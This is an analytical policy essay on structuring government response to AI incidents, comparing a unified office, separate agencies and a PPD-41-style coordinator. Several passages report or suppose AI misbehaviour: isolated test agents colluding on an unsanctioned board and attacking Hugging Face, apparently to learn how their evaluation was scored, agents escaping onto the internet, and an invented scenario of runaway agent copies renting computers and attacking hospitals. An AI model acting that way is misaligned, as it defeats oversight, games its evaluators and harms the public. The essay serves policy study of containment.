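The Federation of American Scientists' memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* is the fullest American design for a single office. It proposes enlarging CAISI into "CAISI+", which would test advanced models, do research and coordinate the response to crises. Congress would make the director of CAISI+ the president's principal adviser on AI risks. The director could put warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of senior national security officials. This would directly address the problem of the junior official who does not know whom to tell. The memo estimates running costs of $67 million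 to $155 million a year, compared with the $10 million that CAISI received in mid-2025. It leaves open whether CAISI+ would need new legal powers, such as demanding documents after an incident.

Other groups also want a unified structure, but they mean different things by it. Wasil and colleagues propose a coordinating unit for all three threats, modeled on the White House pandemic office created after COVID-19. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024), a draft law, combines a dedicated government office, emergency powers and a permit system for AI development. The center's 2025 version treats bioterrorism, war between states and AI escaping human oversight as parts of one problem.

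ControlAI's *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* call for an independent AI security agency outside the Commerce Department, with power to enforce safety standards. Several commissioners with staggered terms would lead it. That protects a regulator from political pressure, but it is an odd choice for an emergency, when a majority vote may take too long. The three bills before Congress that Transformer describes would instead put the regulator inside Commerce. Each of these proposals is for a single regulator rather than a single emergency service.

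Supporters of closer cooperation do not necessarily support a single office, though the two positions are easy to confuse. For example, the think tank CNAS (2025) recommends regular exercises with companies and stronger links between the agencies that would respond to an AI incident, both of which are possible with several separate institutions.

Quarantelli wanted one organisation to coordinate disaster planning, but his views do not support putting one person in command of the response. He rejected the military idea of command and control for disasters, and thought planners worried more than responders did about "who is in charge?" He expected many groups to act at once under their own authority during a disaster, and thought that nobody could control them all or should try.

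His reasons are convincing for an earthquake, where neighbours do most of the early rescue work without needing orders. They fit some AI decisions less well. A developer cannot obey two agencies if one orders it to withdraw a model and the other orders it not to. Somebody needs the final say on a shutdown, even if dozens of organisations do the rest of the work independently. This justifies a single decision-maker for a few drastic measures, but not a single office for everything.

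### A queueing illustration

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives another reason to pool scarce staff and shows when pooling does harm. The figures here are invented for illustration.

Suppose there are three separate offices, one for each threat, and each has one response team. Each office receives an incident every 10 days on average, and its team takes 5 days on average to handle one. Both the gaps between incidents and the handling times are random (they follow exponential distributions, the usual simple assumption). Let λ be the number of incidents that arrive at an office per day, so λ = 0.1, and let μ be the number that a busy team can finish per day, so μ = 0.2. The team is then busy for a fraction ρ = λ/μ = 0.5 of the time. The average wait before the team starts on an incident is

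wait = ρ / (μ − λ) = 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 days.

With a 5-day wait and 5 days of handling, an incident takes 10 days from report to resolution. The wait is this long even though the team is idle half the time, because random incidents come in bunches. One office may have a queue while another has nothing to do.

Now put the three teams in one office, where any free team takes the next incident. Incidents arrive at a combined rate of Λ = 0.3 per day. The workload is a = Λ/μ = 1.5, which means that one and a half teams are busy on average, and each team is still busy for ρ = a/3 = 0.5 of the time. An incident has to wait only if all three teams are busy when it arrives. The probability of that, C, comes from a standard result known as the Erlang C formula, which for three teams is

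C = B / (1 + a + a²/2 + B), where B = a³ / (6(1 − ρ)).

Here B = 1.125 and C is about 0.24. The average wait is

wait = C / (3μ − Λ) = 0.24 / 0.3 = about 0.8 days,

so resolution takes about 5.8 days. The same three teams, working no faster, resolve incidents in a little over half the time.

That result assumes every team handles every kind of incident as well as a specialist would. Suppose instead that the pooled teams are generalists who need 7.5 days per incident. The workload rises to 2.25, each team is busy three quarters of the time, and C rises to about 0.57. The average wait is about 5.7 days and resolution takes about 13.2 days, which is worse than with three separate offices. Lost skill makes each incident take longer and leaves the teams less spare time for the next one.

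| Arrangement | Handling time (days) | Average wait (days) | Average time to resolution (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate offices | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| One office, no loss of skill | 5 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| One office, break-even point | 6.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| One office, generalists half as slow again | 7.5 | 5.7 | 13.2 |

With these numbers, pooling helps as long as generalists take at most about a third longer than specialists. If the teams were busier to begin with, a smaller slowdown would cancel the benefit.

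Pooling also protects against a surge in one kind of threat. Suppose misuse incidents double to one every 5 days while other incidents stay at the same rate. A separate misuse office's backlog would tend to grow for as long as the surge lasted. With three pooled teams that still needed 5 days per incident, the average wait would be about 2.2 days. If the pooled teams were generalists who needed 7.5 days, their backlog would tend to grow too.

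The model leaves out urgency and the possibility that incidents share a cause. Real offices would handle urgent cases first, so a runaway agent would not wait five days behind a minor fraud. If a flaw in one popular AI model produced dozens of reports in a day, they would overwhelm any of these arrangements. The gain comes from sharing teams, so separate offices that readily lent each other staff could get much of it too.

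### The danger of a catch-all office

An office responsible for every AI threat may not know enough about any of them. Emergency managers have some experience of this problem. *A Transforming Field*, from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes how their work has spread from natural disasters into public health, supply chains and cybersecurity. In May 2026, a presidential panel blamed "mission creep" for pushing FEMA beyond its core mission (The Washington Times, 2026).

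Some practitioners see the wide range of duties as a reason to focus on general skills. Chas Eby, a senior emergency official in Maryland, argued in Domestic Preparedness that managers should become "hazard agnostic" and concentrate on skills that every crisis needs, such as incident command, managing resources and communicating with the public. He thinks this helps them cope when budgets are flat or falling. His approach is reasonable for the work of responding to an emergency, but someone who excels at all of these skills might still not know why an AI model failed to follow its instructions.

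Shallow knowledge can also make an emergency worse. Quarantelli points out that firefighters learn to attack a burning building quickly, but should hold back from a fire with unidentified chemicals until they know what is burning. Some fire departments have turned small chemical accidents into large ones by applying their everyday habits. A generalist in an AI office might order an infected machine wiped and restarted, which is often sensible after an ordinary computer intrusion. If an AI agent was responsible, wiping the machine could destroy the only record of what the agent had read and where it had sent copies of itself.

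An AI office would be narrower than FEMA. All its cases would involve AI models, so its staff could share much more knowledge than people who deal with both hurricanes and epidemics. It could leave patients to the health department and foreign agents to the FBI, so it would not need its own doctors or spies. It could also keep specialists in separate divisions. The Federation of American Scientists proposes giving CAISI+ separate directorates for evaluations, emergency response and research, and recruiting 80 to 150 technical staff.

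If one office had a separate division for each threat and staff never moved between them, incidents would wait as long as they would with three separate offices. The divisions would still share a phone line, a hiring team and a director, but the office would lose the benefit of pooling its responders. Training responders to cover for each other would recover some of that benefit, but they would lose some depth of expertise. A government could measure how much before reorganising, by timing specialists and generalists on the same simulated incidents.

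## The case for a separate institution for each threat

Supporters of specialised institutions doubt that the same people could be equally good at catching criminals, countering spies and stopping a runaway AI system, though they can accept that pooled teams clear a backlog faster. Their case is strongest for loss of control, because governments already have police forces, health departments and intelligence agencies for much of the other work.

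### What loss of control demands

Investigating a loss of control incident requires records that matter much less in a fraud or espionage case. To find out why an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, an investigator needs to see the instructions it received, the documents it read, the commands it ran and any reasoning it wrote out. The investigator may also have to rerun the model in a copy of the original setting to see whether it does the same thing. The developer usually holds all of this. Police can get a suspect's messages with a warrant, but most detectives would not know which of a developer's training and test records to ask for, and a company may volunteer less to an office that could prosecute it.

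Someone then has to interpret the records. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes seven indicators for monitoring the risk of loss of control, including manipulation, deception and scheming (covertly pursuing other goals while appearing to do what people want). A false statement from a model could be deception, an ordinary error or an effect of how someone worded the question. Telling these apart takes experience with many models. Somani and colleagues found no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or on the best warning signs. A government needs specialists because generalists have no settled checklist to follow, though specialists will probably be wrong fairly often too.

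An arrest normally stops a criminal, but a runaway AI system is also harder to contain because it could be running in several data centres that belong to different companies, some of them abroad. Responders need to know which operators to call, and they need either legal authority over them or an agreement made in advance. If the system is an open model, which anyone can download and modify, no single developer can withdraw it.

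### Two plans for responding to loss of control

Somani and colleagues divide the work into detection, escalation and containment, and give both governments and developers tasks at each stage. For detection, governments would agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for recognising it, and share more information, including about who has large amounts of computing power. For escalation, developers would write protocols for passing warnings upwards and rehearse them regularly. Governments would consider making companies report AI risks and incidents, and would protect employees who disclose them. For containment, developers would prepare fast, flexible measures, and governments would help secure model weights.

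None of this strictly requires a new agency. But an office that kept the criteria up to date, took part in the rehearsals and knew the people at each developer would have plenty to do between emergencies, and little of that work resembles policing.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) plans for much worse events, in which regaining control is extremely costly. Its stages of detection, verification, response and recovery closely follow NIST's standard sequence for computer security incidents. In the response stage, containment stops the AI system from operating freely, and "threat neutralization" then removes it before anyone lifts the restrictions. Otherwise the system might restart when the network comes back.

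Gruetzemacher also distinguishes accidental from adversarial loss of control. In an accident, AI systems might interact too fast for people to intervene, as trading programs do in a stock market crash. Automatic circuit breakers suit this case, and a regulator could require them in advance at fairly low political cost. In an adversarial incident, an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. Responders then need measures that become steadily more severe, and a higher authority has to approve each step. The severity of the incident determines how far they go:

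| Class | What responders may shut down | Who would have to act or decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre or other facility | Usually the developer, without outside help |
| 1 | Groups of data centres, parts of the network, autonomous robots | Regulators for accidents; national security authorities for adversarial incidents |
| 2 | Critical infrastructure on a wide scale, including electricity | The highest political level |

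Class 2 containment measures could cut off food, water and medical supplies for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would therefore use a class of containment only when the incident is roughly as damaging as the containment would be. Police forces and computer security teams don't ordinarily make that kind of judgement.

The plan is a good argument for specialist preparation but a weaker one for a single specialist institution. Gruetzemacher thinks developers are the only parties likely to keep an adversarial incident within Class 0, unless governments intervene much more in the industry. Above that level, decisions pass to regulators and then to political leaders. A loss of control office would spend much of an emergency advising others, although its advice could make their decisions much better.

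Such an office would also help with a problem Gruetzemacher raises about new laws. Officials may strengthen critical systems against human attackers and assume that the same measures protect against a hostile AI system. An agency with long experience of burglars and spies could easily make that mistake.

The framework does not cover detection, verification or how responders would tell whether an incident was accidental or adversarial. It also covers international coordination only briefly, though Gruetzemacher acknowledges that no country could manage a major incident alone. These are some of the hardest parts of managing an incident, and nobody has tried either plan in a real catastrophe.

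### What misuse and foreign adversaries demand

Responding to misuse takes less knowledge of AI. Police have to identify the person responsible and collect evidence that a court will accept. If the person has released a pathogen, doctors and public health laboratories have to identify it and treat the patients, whichever chatbot gave the advice. If the person has attacked a company's computers, network defenders have to remove the intruder and restore the data. The AI developer can close an account and hand over the user's messages, but other organizations carry out most of the response.

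Countering foreign adversaries requires secrecy and bargaining. An intelligence agency may learn of a theft from a source it cannot reveal, and may prefer to watch the intruder before acting. Diplomats can threaten sanctions or offer a deal. Deterrence, which means persuading a foreign government that an attack would do it more harm than good, depends on threats that only national leaders can make. A team responsible for loss of control would probably want to cut off the same intruder at once, and would have no foreign government to bargain with.

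RAND researchers have seen how much these responses can differ. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which participants played the US president's most senior national security advisers. The runs had 50 participants in total, about a third of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

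During the first half, the participants' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to move forces to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The participants saw these options as mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help.

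An institution built for one of these responses would be badly suited to another. But the exercise also shows a limit to specialisation. The participants played a group that already brings the main departments together, and the hard choice was between the responses. Three specialised institutions could each have prepared one response well and still left the president to choose among them.

### The view that cybersecurity agencies are enough

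Several security professionals think that governments can use their existing methods and institutions to manage AI agents that hack. Johnson (2026) collected their views in September for *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, after agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other companies had hacked their way onto the open internet. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at CISA, said that companies could monitor what agents do, limit their permissions and detect unusual behaviour. Doing so sacrifices some speed and capability, which he called a familiar problem in cybersecurity.

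Others think the threat is exaggerated. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, replied that this was "not a credible warning", partly because Amodei had not explained how the swarm would survive or escape law enforcement. Matt Tait, formerly of GCHQ, saw no chance that Anthropic's most capable models could copy themselves elsewhere and run, because the supercomputers they need essentially exist only in data centres.

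These experts are right about much of the work. A hospital has to disconnect infected machines and restore its records whether a person or an AI agent broke in, and a cyber agency already knows how to help. The field has also adapted before. According to RAND's *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents*, cyber response grew out of systems for other emergencies, such as natural disasters.

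Tait's argument is less reassuring than it sounds, because an agent can attack outsiders without leaving its developer's computers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 had joined the attack, apparently to learn mainly how the evaluation was scored. An ordinary intrusion investigation could have traced the attack to OpenAI, but it probably would not have shown why the agents did it or whether they would do it again.

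If Tait is right that the strongest models can run only in data centres, containing one requires authority over the companies that operate those centres. CISA's binding directives don't cover these companies, because they apply only to civilian federal agencies. Some loss-of-control incidents also involve no hacking. A cyber agency could reasonably lead the defence of victims' networks, but it would still need people who understand models and someone with power over the machines that run them.

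### Why easily measured work crowds out the rest

A government could put those people inside the cyber agency. The main risk is that they would gradually end up working on ordinary cybercrime.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, developed the standard economic account of this problem. They give the example of paying teachers according to their students' test scores, which critics expect to make teachers spend more time on the tested skills and less on curiosity and creative thinking. Similarly, an office can count cybercrime arrests, warnings and recovered money every month, but loss of control may produce no serious incident for years. In the meantime, an office that is well prepared for one looks much like an office that is poorly prepared.

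In the theory, an employee divides effort among several tasks, and an extra hour is equally tiring whichever task it goes to. Let *a* be the reward for each unit of measured performance on a task, and let *m* be how much an extra hour raises that measure. The employee works on the task only if

*a* × *m* = *c*,

where *c* is the personal cost of one more hour. Since *c* is the same for every task, the employee drops any task for which *a* × *m* is lower. If an office rewards results against cybercrime and cannot measure readiness for loss of control, readiness gets no effort. Paying a fixed salary with no reward for either task can work better, because people will do some work without a bonus and then have no reason to favour one task.

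The office could instead offer a much larger reward for the task that is hard to measure, but pay would then depend heavily on luck. The cost of that risk to the employee is

(*r*/2) × *a*² × σ²,

where *r* is how strongly the employee dislikes risk and σ² is the variance of the random error in the measure. Suppose an extra hour of preparing for loss of control raises its measure by only a tenth as much as an extra hour on cybercrime raises its own, and that both measures are equally noisy. The reward *a* then has to be ten times as large, and the cost of the risk is a hundred times as large.

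Holmstrom and Milgrom's solution is to separate the jobs. They prove that, under their assumptions, an employer with two equally able employees should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and give the other the rest, with weaker incentives. For an AI office, this would mean crediting the cybercrime staff for their cases while giving the loss of control staff a steady budget that doesn't depend on how many incidents they handle.

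Government officials seldom earn commissions, so the theory fits them only loosely. Promotions, press coverage and budgets can have a similar effect, especially on a director who has to justify the office's spending every year. Separate divisions within one office would not entirely solve the problem if the director could move staff between them. A budget reserved for loss of control would solve much of it without a separate agency.

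The theory doesn't support one institution for each threat either. Biological attacks are rare, and success against spies is hard to measure. A government that grouped tasks by how easily it could measure them would put biological attacks and spying with loss of control and leave everyday cybercrime by itself. So the argument mainly supports protecting work on rare emergencies from the demands of frequent ones.

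Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their theory caricatures how employers design jobs. It assumes that an employer can divide work into small tasks and group them freely, and it leaves out cases where doing one task makes another easier. This omission matters for AI emergencies because everyday intrusions give investigators practice. RAND points out that a major cyber incident can be hard to tell from an everyday one at first, so staff who saw only the rare cases might be slower to recognise one.

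### Gaps between institutions, and what overlap can do

The most serious objection to separate institutions is that each may leave an incident to the others. Suppose an AI agent copies a company's customer records to a foreign server. The police may think the agent was out of control, the loss of control office may suspect a foreign spy, and the intelligence agency may see an ordinary theft. Each then has a plausible reason to wait for another to act. The same can happen between divisions of a single office, but they share a director who can decide which of them should act.

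Governments could close part of the gap by requiring the institution that first receives a report to keep it until another formally accepts it. The institutions could also agree on steps that are worth taking whatever the cause. Participants in the exercise by Smith and colleagues identified several of these "no-regret" responses, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. Officials can use joint exercises to find where a case would get lost. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing Cabinet members.

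Another answer is to make the institutions overlap deliberately, so that two of them screen the same reports. The benefit depends on how independent the two institutions are of each other. The following figures are invented for illustration.

Suppose each of two desks misses 20% of real incidents. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. But the desks may rely on the same company report or the same faulty monitoring software. Suppose half of each desk's misses have a cause that affects both. Then both desks miss 10% of all incidents for that shared reason. Of the other 90%, each desk misses one in nine, which makes up the rest of its 20%. The share that both miss is

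10% + 90% × (1/9) × (1/9) = about 11%.

The second desk still prevents a little under half of the misses that would occur with one desk, down from four fifths.

Having two desks screen the same reports also raises more false alarms. If each desk wrongly flags 5% of harmless events, and these errors are independent, at least one desk flags 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of them. Among 1,000 reports of which only 10 are real incidents, false alarms would rise from about 50 to about 97, and the same few experts would have to check them all.

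These figures assume that each desk works as hard as it would alone. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this may not be true. Many people wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities after the September 11 attacks, and he argued that adding them could backfire. Besides shared failures, he described "social shirking", in which people are less careful because they expect someone else to catch the problem. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that social shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed it, and apparently none noticed that some switches were upside down.

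In the example, shirking could cancel the benefit of a second desk. If the desks' misses are independent, two desks do no better than one careful desk once each desk's miss rate rises from 20% to about 45%. If half the misses share a cause, a rise to 33% is enough.

Sagan's third concern was overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. An AI developer might do this if it assumed that two government offices would catch anything its own staff missed. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Shared failures could make extra guards harmful, and shirking made those failures worse, but overcompensation did not make the system backfire.

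How much this matters depends on numbers that nobody has. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) shows that Sagan's result is sensitive to his assumptions. In Sagan's example, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. When Bunn instead had each new guard lower the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the force never collapsed. Even with Sagan's numbers, two guards who act independently are 84% effective together, compared with 75% for one. The danger is greater with many overlapping offices than with two.

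Bunn adds that hiring guards in a hurry can lower their quality, because employers relax background checks and shorten training. This is a concern for a second desk because AI experts are scarce. He recommends using mock attacks to see how guards perform in practice. A government could similarly send its desks invented reports without warning and check whether each desk does worse when it knows the other is also looking at them.

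When two institutions look for incidents, one can notice what the other missed. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory leaves out this benefit because it counts only the total effort that goes into a task. The theory therefore appears to rule out a second institution. Under it, an employer should never make two people jointly responsible for the same task, because that exposes both to the risk of a bad result without getting any more work done. The benefit of a second institution largely disappears once an incident is under way, when two institutions that both believe they are in charge can give a developer conflicting orders. Separate institutions could therefore share the work of detection, but each response would still need one of them in charge, and someone would have to choose which.

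## The case for a shared coordinator with specialised leads

A shared coordinator would make that choice. It would also take and sort the first reports, speak to the public and run joint exercises. Specialist agencies named in advance would handle investigation and containment.

The shared coordinator would take reports, brief the press and run exercises, because these jobs suffer most when several agencies do them separately. If each agency takes its own reports, victims have to guess which kind of threat they face before they can report it. Two agencies that each brief the press may contradict each other, and agencies that rehearse alone never practise handing over a case.

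### The model in PPD-41

The US government already handles large cyberattacks in roughly this way under *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (PPD-41), which President Obama issued in July 2016. The directive applies to any event on or through a computer network that endangers computers, the equipment they control or the information they hold. The definition doesn't depend on who caused the event, so it would cover an AI agent that broke into a network without instructions. It wouldn't cover a chatbot helping someone with a pathogen.

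Federal agencies respond along three "lines of effort", which run at the same time:

| Line of effort | Main work | Lead agency in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat response | Investigating, collecting evidence, identifying the culprit, disrupting the attack | The FBI and the National Cyber Investigative Joint Task Force, for the Justice Department |
| Asset response | Helping victims to protect and restore their systems; finding others at risk | The National Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Center, for the Department of Homeland Security |
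| Intelligence support | Analysing threats, sharing intelligence, finding gaps in what the government knows | The Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, for the Director of National Intelligence |

The FBI is responsible for pursuing the culprit because a foreign state is often a possible suspect in a serious cyberattack. This lets one agency start the pursuit before anyone knows whether the attacker is a gang or a government. A federal agency that is attacked also has to keep its own services running, a task the government usually leaves to private companies when they are the victims.

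Agencies handle most incidents through ordinary channels. They can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group for a "significant" incident, meaning one likely to do demonstrable harm to, for example, national security, the economy or public health. Senior committees of the National Security Council or a White House panel called the Cyber Response Group can order them to form one. Agencies must also form one if two agencies that usually sit on that panel ask for it, or if the incident affects infrastructure companies where the homeland security secretary thinks a cyberattack could be catastrophic. Agencies formed one in December 2020, after Russian spies got into federal networks through software made by SolarWinds.

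The group normally consists of the three lead agencies and the department responsible for the affected sector, such as Treasury for banks. It can also include states, companies and foreign governments. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) gives the working details. Each agency needs a trained senior executive to oversee its part, and a plan for incidents that exceed its normal capacity. If the attack also does physical damage, the group combines with the one managing that damage. The group dissolves once a single agency can finish the job. The head of the Cyber Response Group then orders a review, with a report due in 30 days.

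Lisa Monaco, Obama's homeland security adviser, said PPD-41 would help victims who ask "who do I call for help?", according to MeriTalk's *New White House Directive Amps Up Federal Cyber Response*. In practice this meant a published list of contacts rather than a single phone line, and a rule that whichever agency hears of an incident first must quickly tell the others. The rule works for an ordinary intrusion because every agency on the list would recognise one. Warnings about AI models are harder to recognise, so an AI version would probably need a shared desk with specialist staff.

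### What has changed since 2016

PPD-41 appears to still be in force. Presidential directives outlast the president who signed them unless a later one replaces them, the privacy group EPIC explains in *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025). The Trump administration planned to re-examine PPD-41, including its lead agencies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025). The administration's cybersecurity strategy came out in March 2026 but left specific directives to a later plan, Axios reported in *Trump administration drops first cybersecurity strategy of second term* (2026). No replacement seems to be public, though presidents can keep such directives secret.

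The bodies that PPD-41 relies on have changed much more. The asset response centre became part of CISA, which Congress created in 2018. By June 2026, CISA was preparing to hire hundreds of people after heavy staff losses, DiMolfetta reports in *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD* (2026).

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that other units of her office would absorb the intelligence centre's core functions. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* called the centre redundant, partly because many other bodies already coordinate cyber issues, and put the saving at $10 million a year. Officials told Defense One (2025) that the centre was critical for sharing cyber information within the US government and with other governments. The director's office keeps the task under PPD-41 even without a separate centre.

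PPD-41 also put a White House cybersecurity coordinator, "or an equivalent successor", in charge of the Cyber Response Group. The White House abolished the coordinator's post in 2018. The nearest equivalent is now arguably the National Cyber Director, whose office Congress set up in 2021.

CISA's 2024 draft update of the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* keeps PPD-41's structure and adds the victim's own response as a fourth line of effort. The addition would suit AI incidents because the developer often has both the records and the means to stop the model.

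### Leadership by task or by hazard

PPD-41 divides leadership by task, so the FBI leads the investigation regardless of whether the attacker is a teenager or a foreign army. Britain assigns lead departments by hazard, so terrorism and epidemics have different leads.

Under a hazard plan, officials have to decide what kind of event they face before they know who is in charge. Under a task plan they can start immediately, but no agency is responsible for the whole response. PPD-41, for example, gives a Unified Coordination Group three lead agencies and no head. A hazard plan makes responsibility clearer, since everyone knows which minister has to answer for a badly managed epidemic.

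PPD-41 makes some exceptions to its own principle, in which leadership depends on who owns the network. The defense secretary manages both threat response and asset response on the military's network, and the Director of National Intelligence does the same for the intelligence agencies' networks.

For AI, the list of tasks is also incomplete. The FBI pursues culprits and CISA helps victims, but neither has the job of finding every running copy of a model, working out why it acted as it did and getting data centres to stop running it. A government could make this a separate line of effort, perhaps called "model response". Plausible leads include NIST's AI centre, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, which both helped produce the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA. NIST's centre can't give orders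 to data centres, so its engineers would need someone else's legal authority.

### One event under three designs

The following scenario is invented. In March, a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of an American developer's best model. By June, a corrupt officer in that service has sold a copy to an extortion gang. The gang removes the safeguards and rents computing power from data centres in the United States and two other countries. Its AI agents then break into American hospitals, lock the patient records and demand payment. In July, the gang becomes alarmed by the attention and tries to shut the agents down. Some copies stop, but others have used ransom money to rent computers that the gang doesn't know about, and they continue attacking hospitals.

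In the table, the coordinator uses PPD-41's division by task, with model response added.

| | One office | Separate institutions | Coordinator with leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: theft | The developer tells the office, and its director decides what to do | The developer tells the counterintelligence agency, which decides alone | The developer tells the coordinator, who alerts the leads; the FBI decides how to investigate |
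| June: extortion | Hospitals tell the police or CISA, who should tell the office; its director decides | Hospitals tell the police, who decide how to pursue the gang | Hospitals tell any agency, which must tell the coordinator; the FBI decides how to pursue the gang and CISA how to help the hospitals |
| July: runaway copies | The office's own investigators tell the director, who decides on a shutdown | The police tell the loss of control institution, if they realise what has happened; each decides within its own powers | The FBI or CISA tells the coordinator, who brings in the model response lead; that lead decides how to stop the copies |

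In March the most likely failure is secrecy. A counterintelligence agency may want to watch the thieves for months, and it has little reason to warn the police that a powerful model may soon be circulating without safeguards. A single office would not necessarily solve this, because its counterintelligence staff could keep the file from colleagues who lack the right clearance. A coordinator could ask only for notice that a copy of the model is outside the developer's control, which would let engineers work out how to recognise its activity. But intelligence officers might refuse even that, and they could cite PPD-41, which requires a Unified Coordination Group to protect their sources and methods.

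The developer might also prefer silence. Under PPD-41, federal responders generally defer to the victim about notifying other companies and the public, although they can make a public statement when a significant federal interest requires it. This deference encourages companies to report ordinary intrusions, but it is a poor default for stolen model weights, because the people most at risk are those the thief might use the model to harm.

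In June the hospitals see an ordinary ransom demand. They have no reason to call an AI office, so a single office depends on the police or CISA to notice something odd and pass it on. Separate institutions have the same problem, and under that arrangement the police may also know nothing about the theft in March. The coordinator is more likely to connect the two events because it has both reports. It would still need a way to pick out the relevant cases, since the FBI receives thousands of ransomware complaints a year.

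By July the gang knows that it has lost control, but it is unlikely to report this. The October guidance defines a control incident by the limits that an agent's operator has set, and the operator here is arguably the gang. The guidance's request to notify the government does not help here. Officials would probably learn that the gang had lost control only when attacks continued after the arrests, and the police might first assume that they had missed an accomplice.

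The agencies now want different things. Detectives have seized some of the gang's servers and want to preserve them as evidence. Engineers want to run the software on those servers to find the other copies. Intelligence officers want to leave one copy alone for a while because it might lead back to the service that stole the model. A single office handles this stage best because its director can settle the dispute in one meeting, while separate institutions could argue for days. The coordinator can bring all the parties together within an hour, but under PPD-41's rules it couldn't order the FBI to give the engineers the servers.

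Assigning the lead by hazard would make this event harder to manage. The event starts as espionage, becomes a crime and ends as loss of control, so the lead would change twice, and each new lead would have to learn the case partway through. Assigning leads by task would let the FBI and CISA keep the same jobs from June onwards, and the only change in July would be more work for the engineers.

### The power to settle disputes

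Critics of coordinators can point to the argument over the servers. A coordinator without money or legal power can hold meetings but can't make an agency give way. The White House wrote this limit into PPD-41, under which a Unified Coordination Group should produce "unity of effort" without altering any agency's authority or command. Agencies keep control of their own people and equipment unless they agree otherwise. Even when an attack has affected several federal agencies, the owner of a damaged system decides when to restart it, and the others can only send a written recommendation.

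Disagreements go up to the Cyber Response Group, and from there to a committee of deputy department heads. The annex has deadlines of 90 to 180 days for procedures, training and plans, but none for settling a dispute during an incident.

A coordinator without formal powers also depends heavily on the president's favour. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was once a close ally of Trump but lost favour as he clashed with other officials over AI security, according to *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (Geller, 2026). *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Clayton was to run the office temporarily, on top of his intelligence and AI duties. Clayton may get more cooperation than Cairncross did, since he already oversees the intelligence agencies. But PPD-41 makes his intelligence office one of the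 three leads, so he could have to settle disputes involving his own staff.

The current AI coordinator, the Super Intelligence Force, also doesn't include CISA, which would automatically sit in a Unified Coordination Group as a lead agency. Geller reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) that experts think CISA's absence could hamper the Force's work with the companies that run critical infrastructure.

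Supporters of a coordinator can reply that it needs only a few well-defined powers, such as setting deadlines and assigning a lead, whose appointment stands during any appeal. In July the coordinator might put the engineers in charge of stopping the copies, give the FBI two hours to duplicate the seized servers for them, and let any agency that objects take its case to the president by evening. The FBI would still decide how to preserve the evidence, and the engineers how to stop the model. The coordinator would need no detectives or laboratories of its own, so it would be much smaller than a single office for all AI threats.

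The president could grant these powers over most executive agencies without waiting for Congress because, as EPIC notes, a presidential directive has the same legal effect as an executive order. But only Congress can appropriate money for the coordinator's budget. Until it did, the coordinator would have to borrow staff from the agencies whose disputes it was settling.

The choice of structure may be secondary. Cilluffo and Sellers (2026) argue in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here’s the mission* that clear objectives, authority and accountability matter more than whether an AI czar, a new force or existing agencies take charge. Both work on threats to critical infrastructure at Auburn University, where they have learned that warnings achieve little unless someone has the power, resources and responsibility to act. They published this in September 2026, less than two weeks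 before Trump announced a task force with no budget or statutory authority.

They are right that a well-equipped body of almost any design would do better than a powerless one. But clear objectives would not have ended the July dispute, because the detectives, engineers and intelligence officers all knew their objectives, and these conflicted. The form of organisation determines who can choose between conflicting objectives.

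Several measures that Cilluffo and Sellers propose would help under any of the three designs. Companies would have to report serious incidents quickly and preserve the evidence. AI providers would warn each other about dangerous users, so that a gang banned from one service couldn't move to another unnoticed. When a model's abilities exceeded its safeguards, designated authorities could limit or suspend high-consequence work on it.

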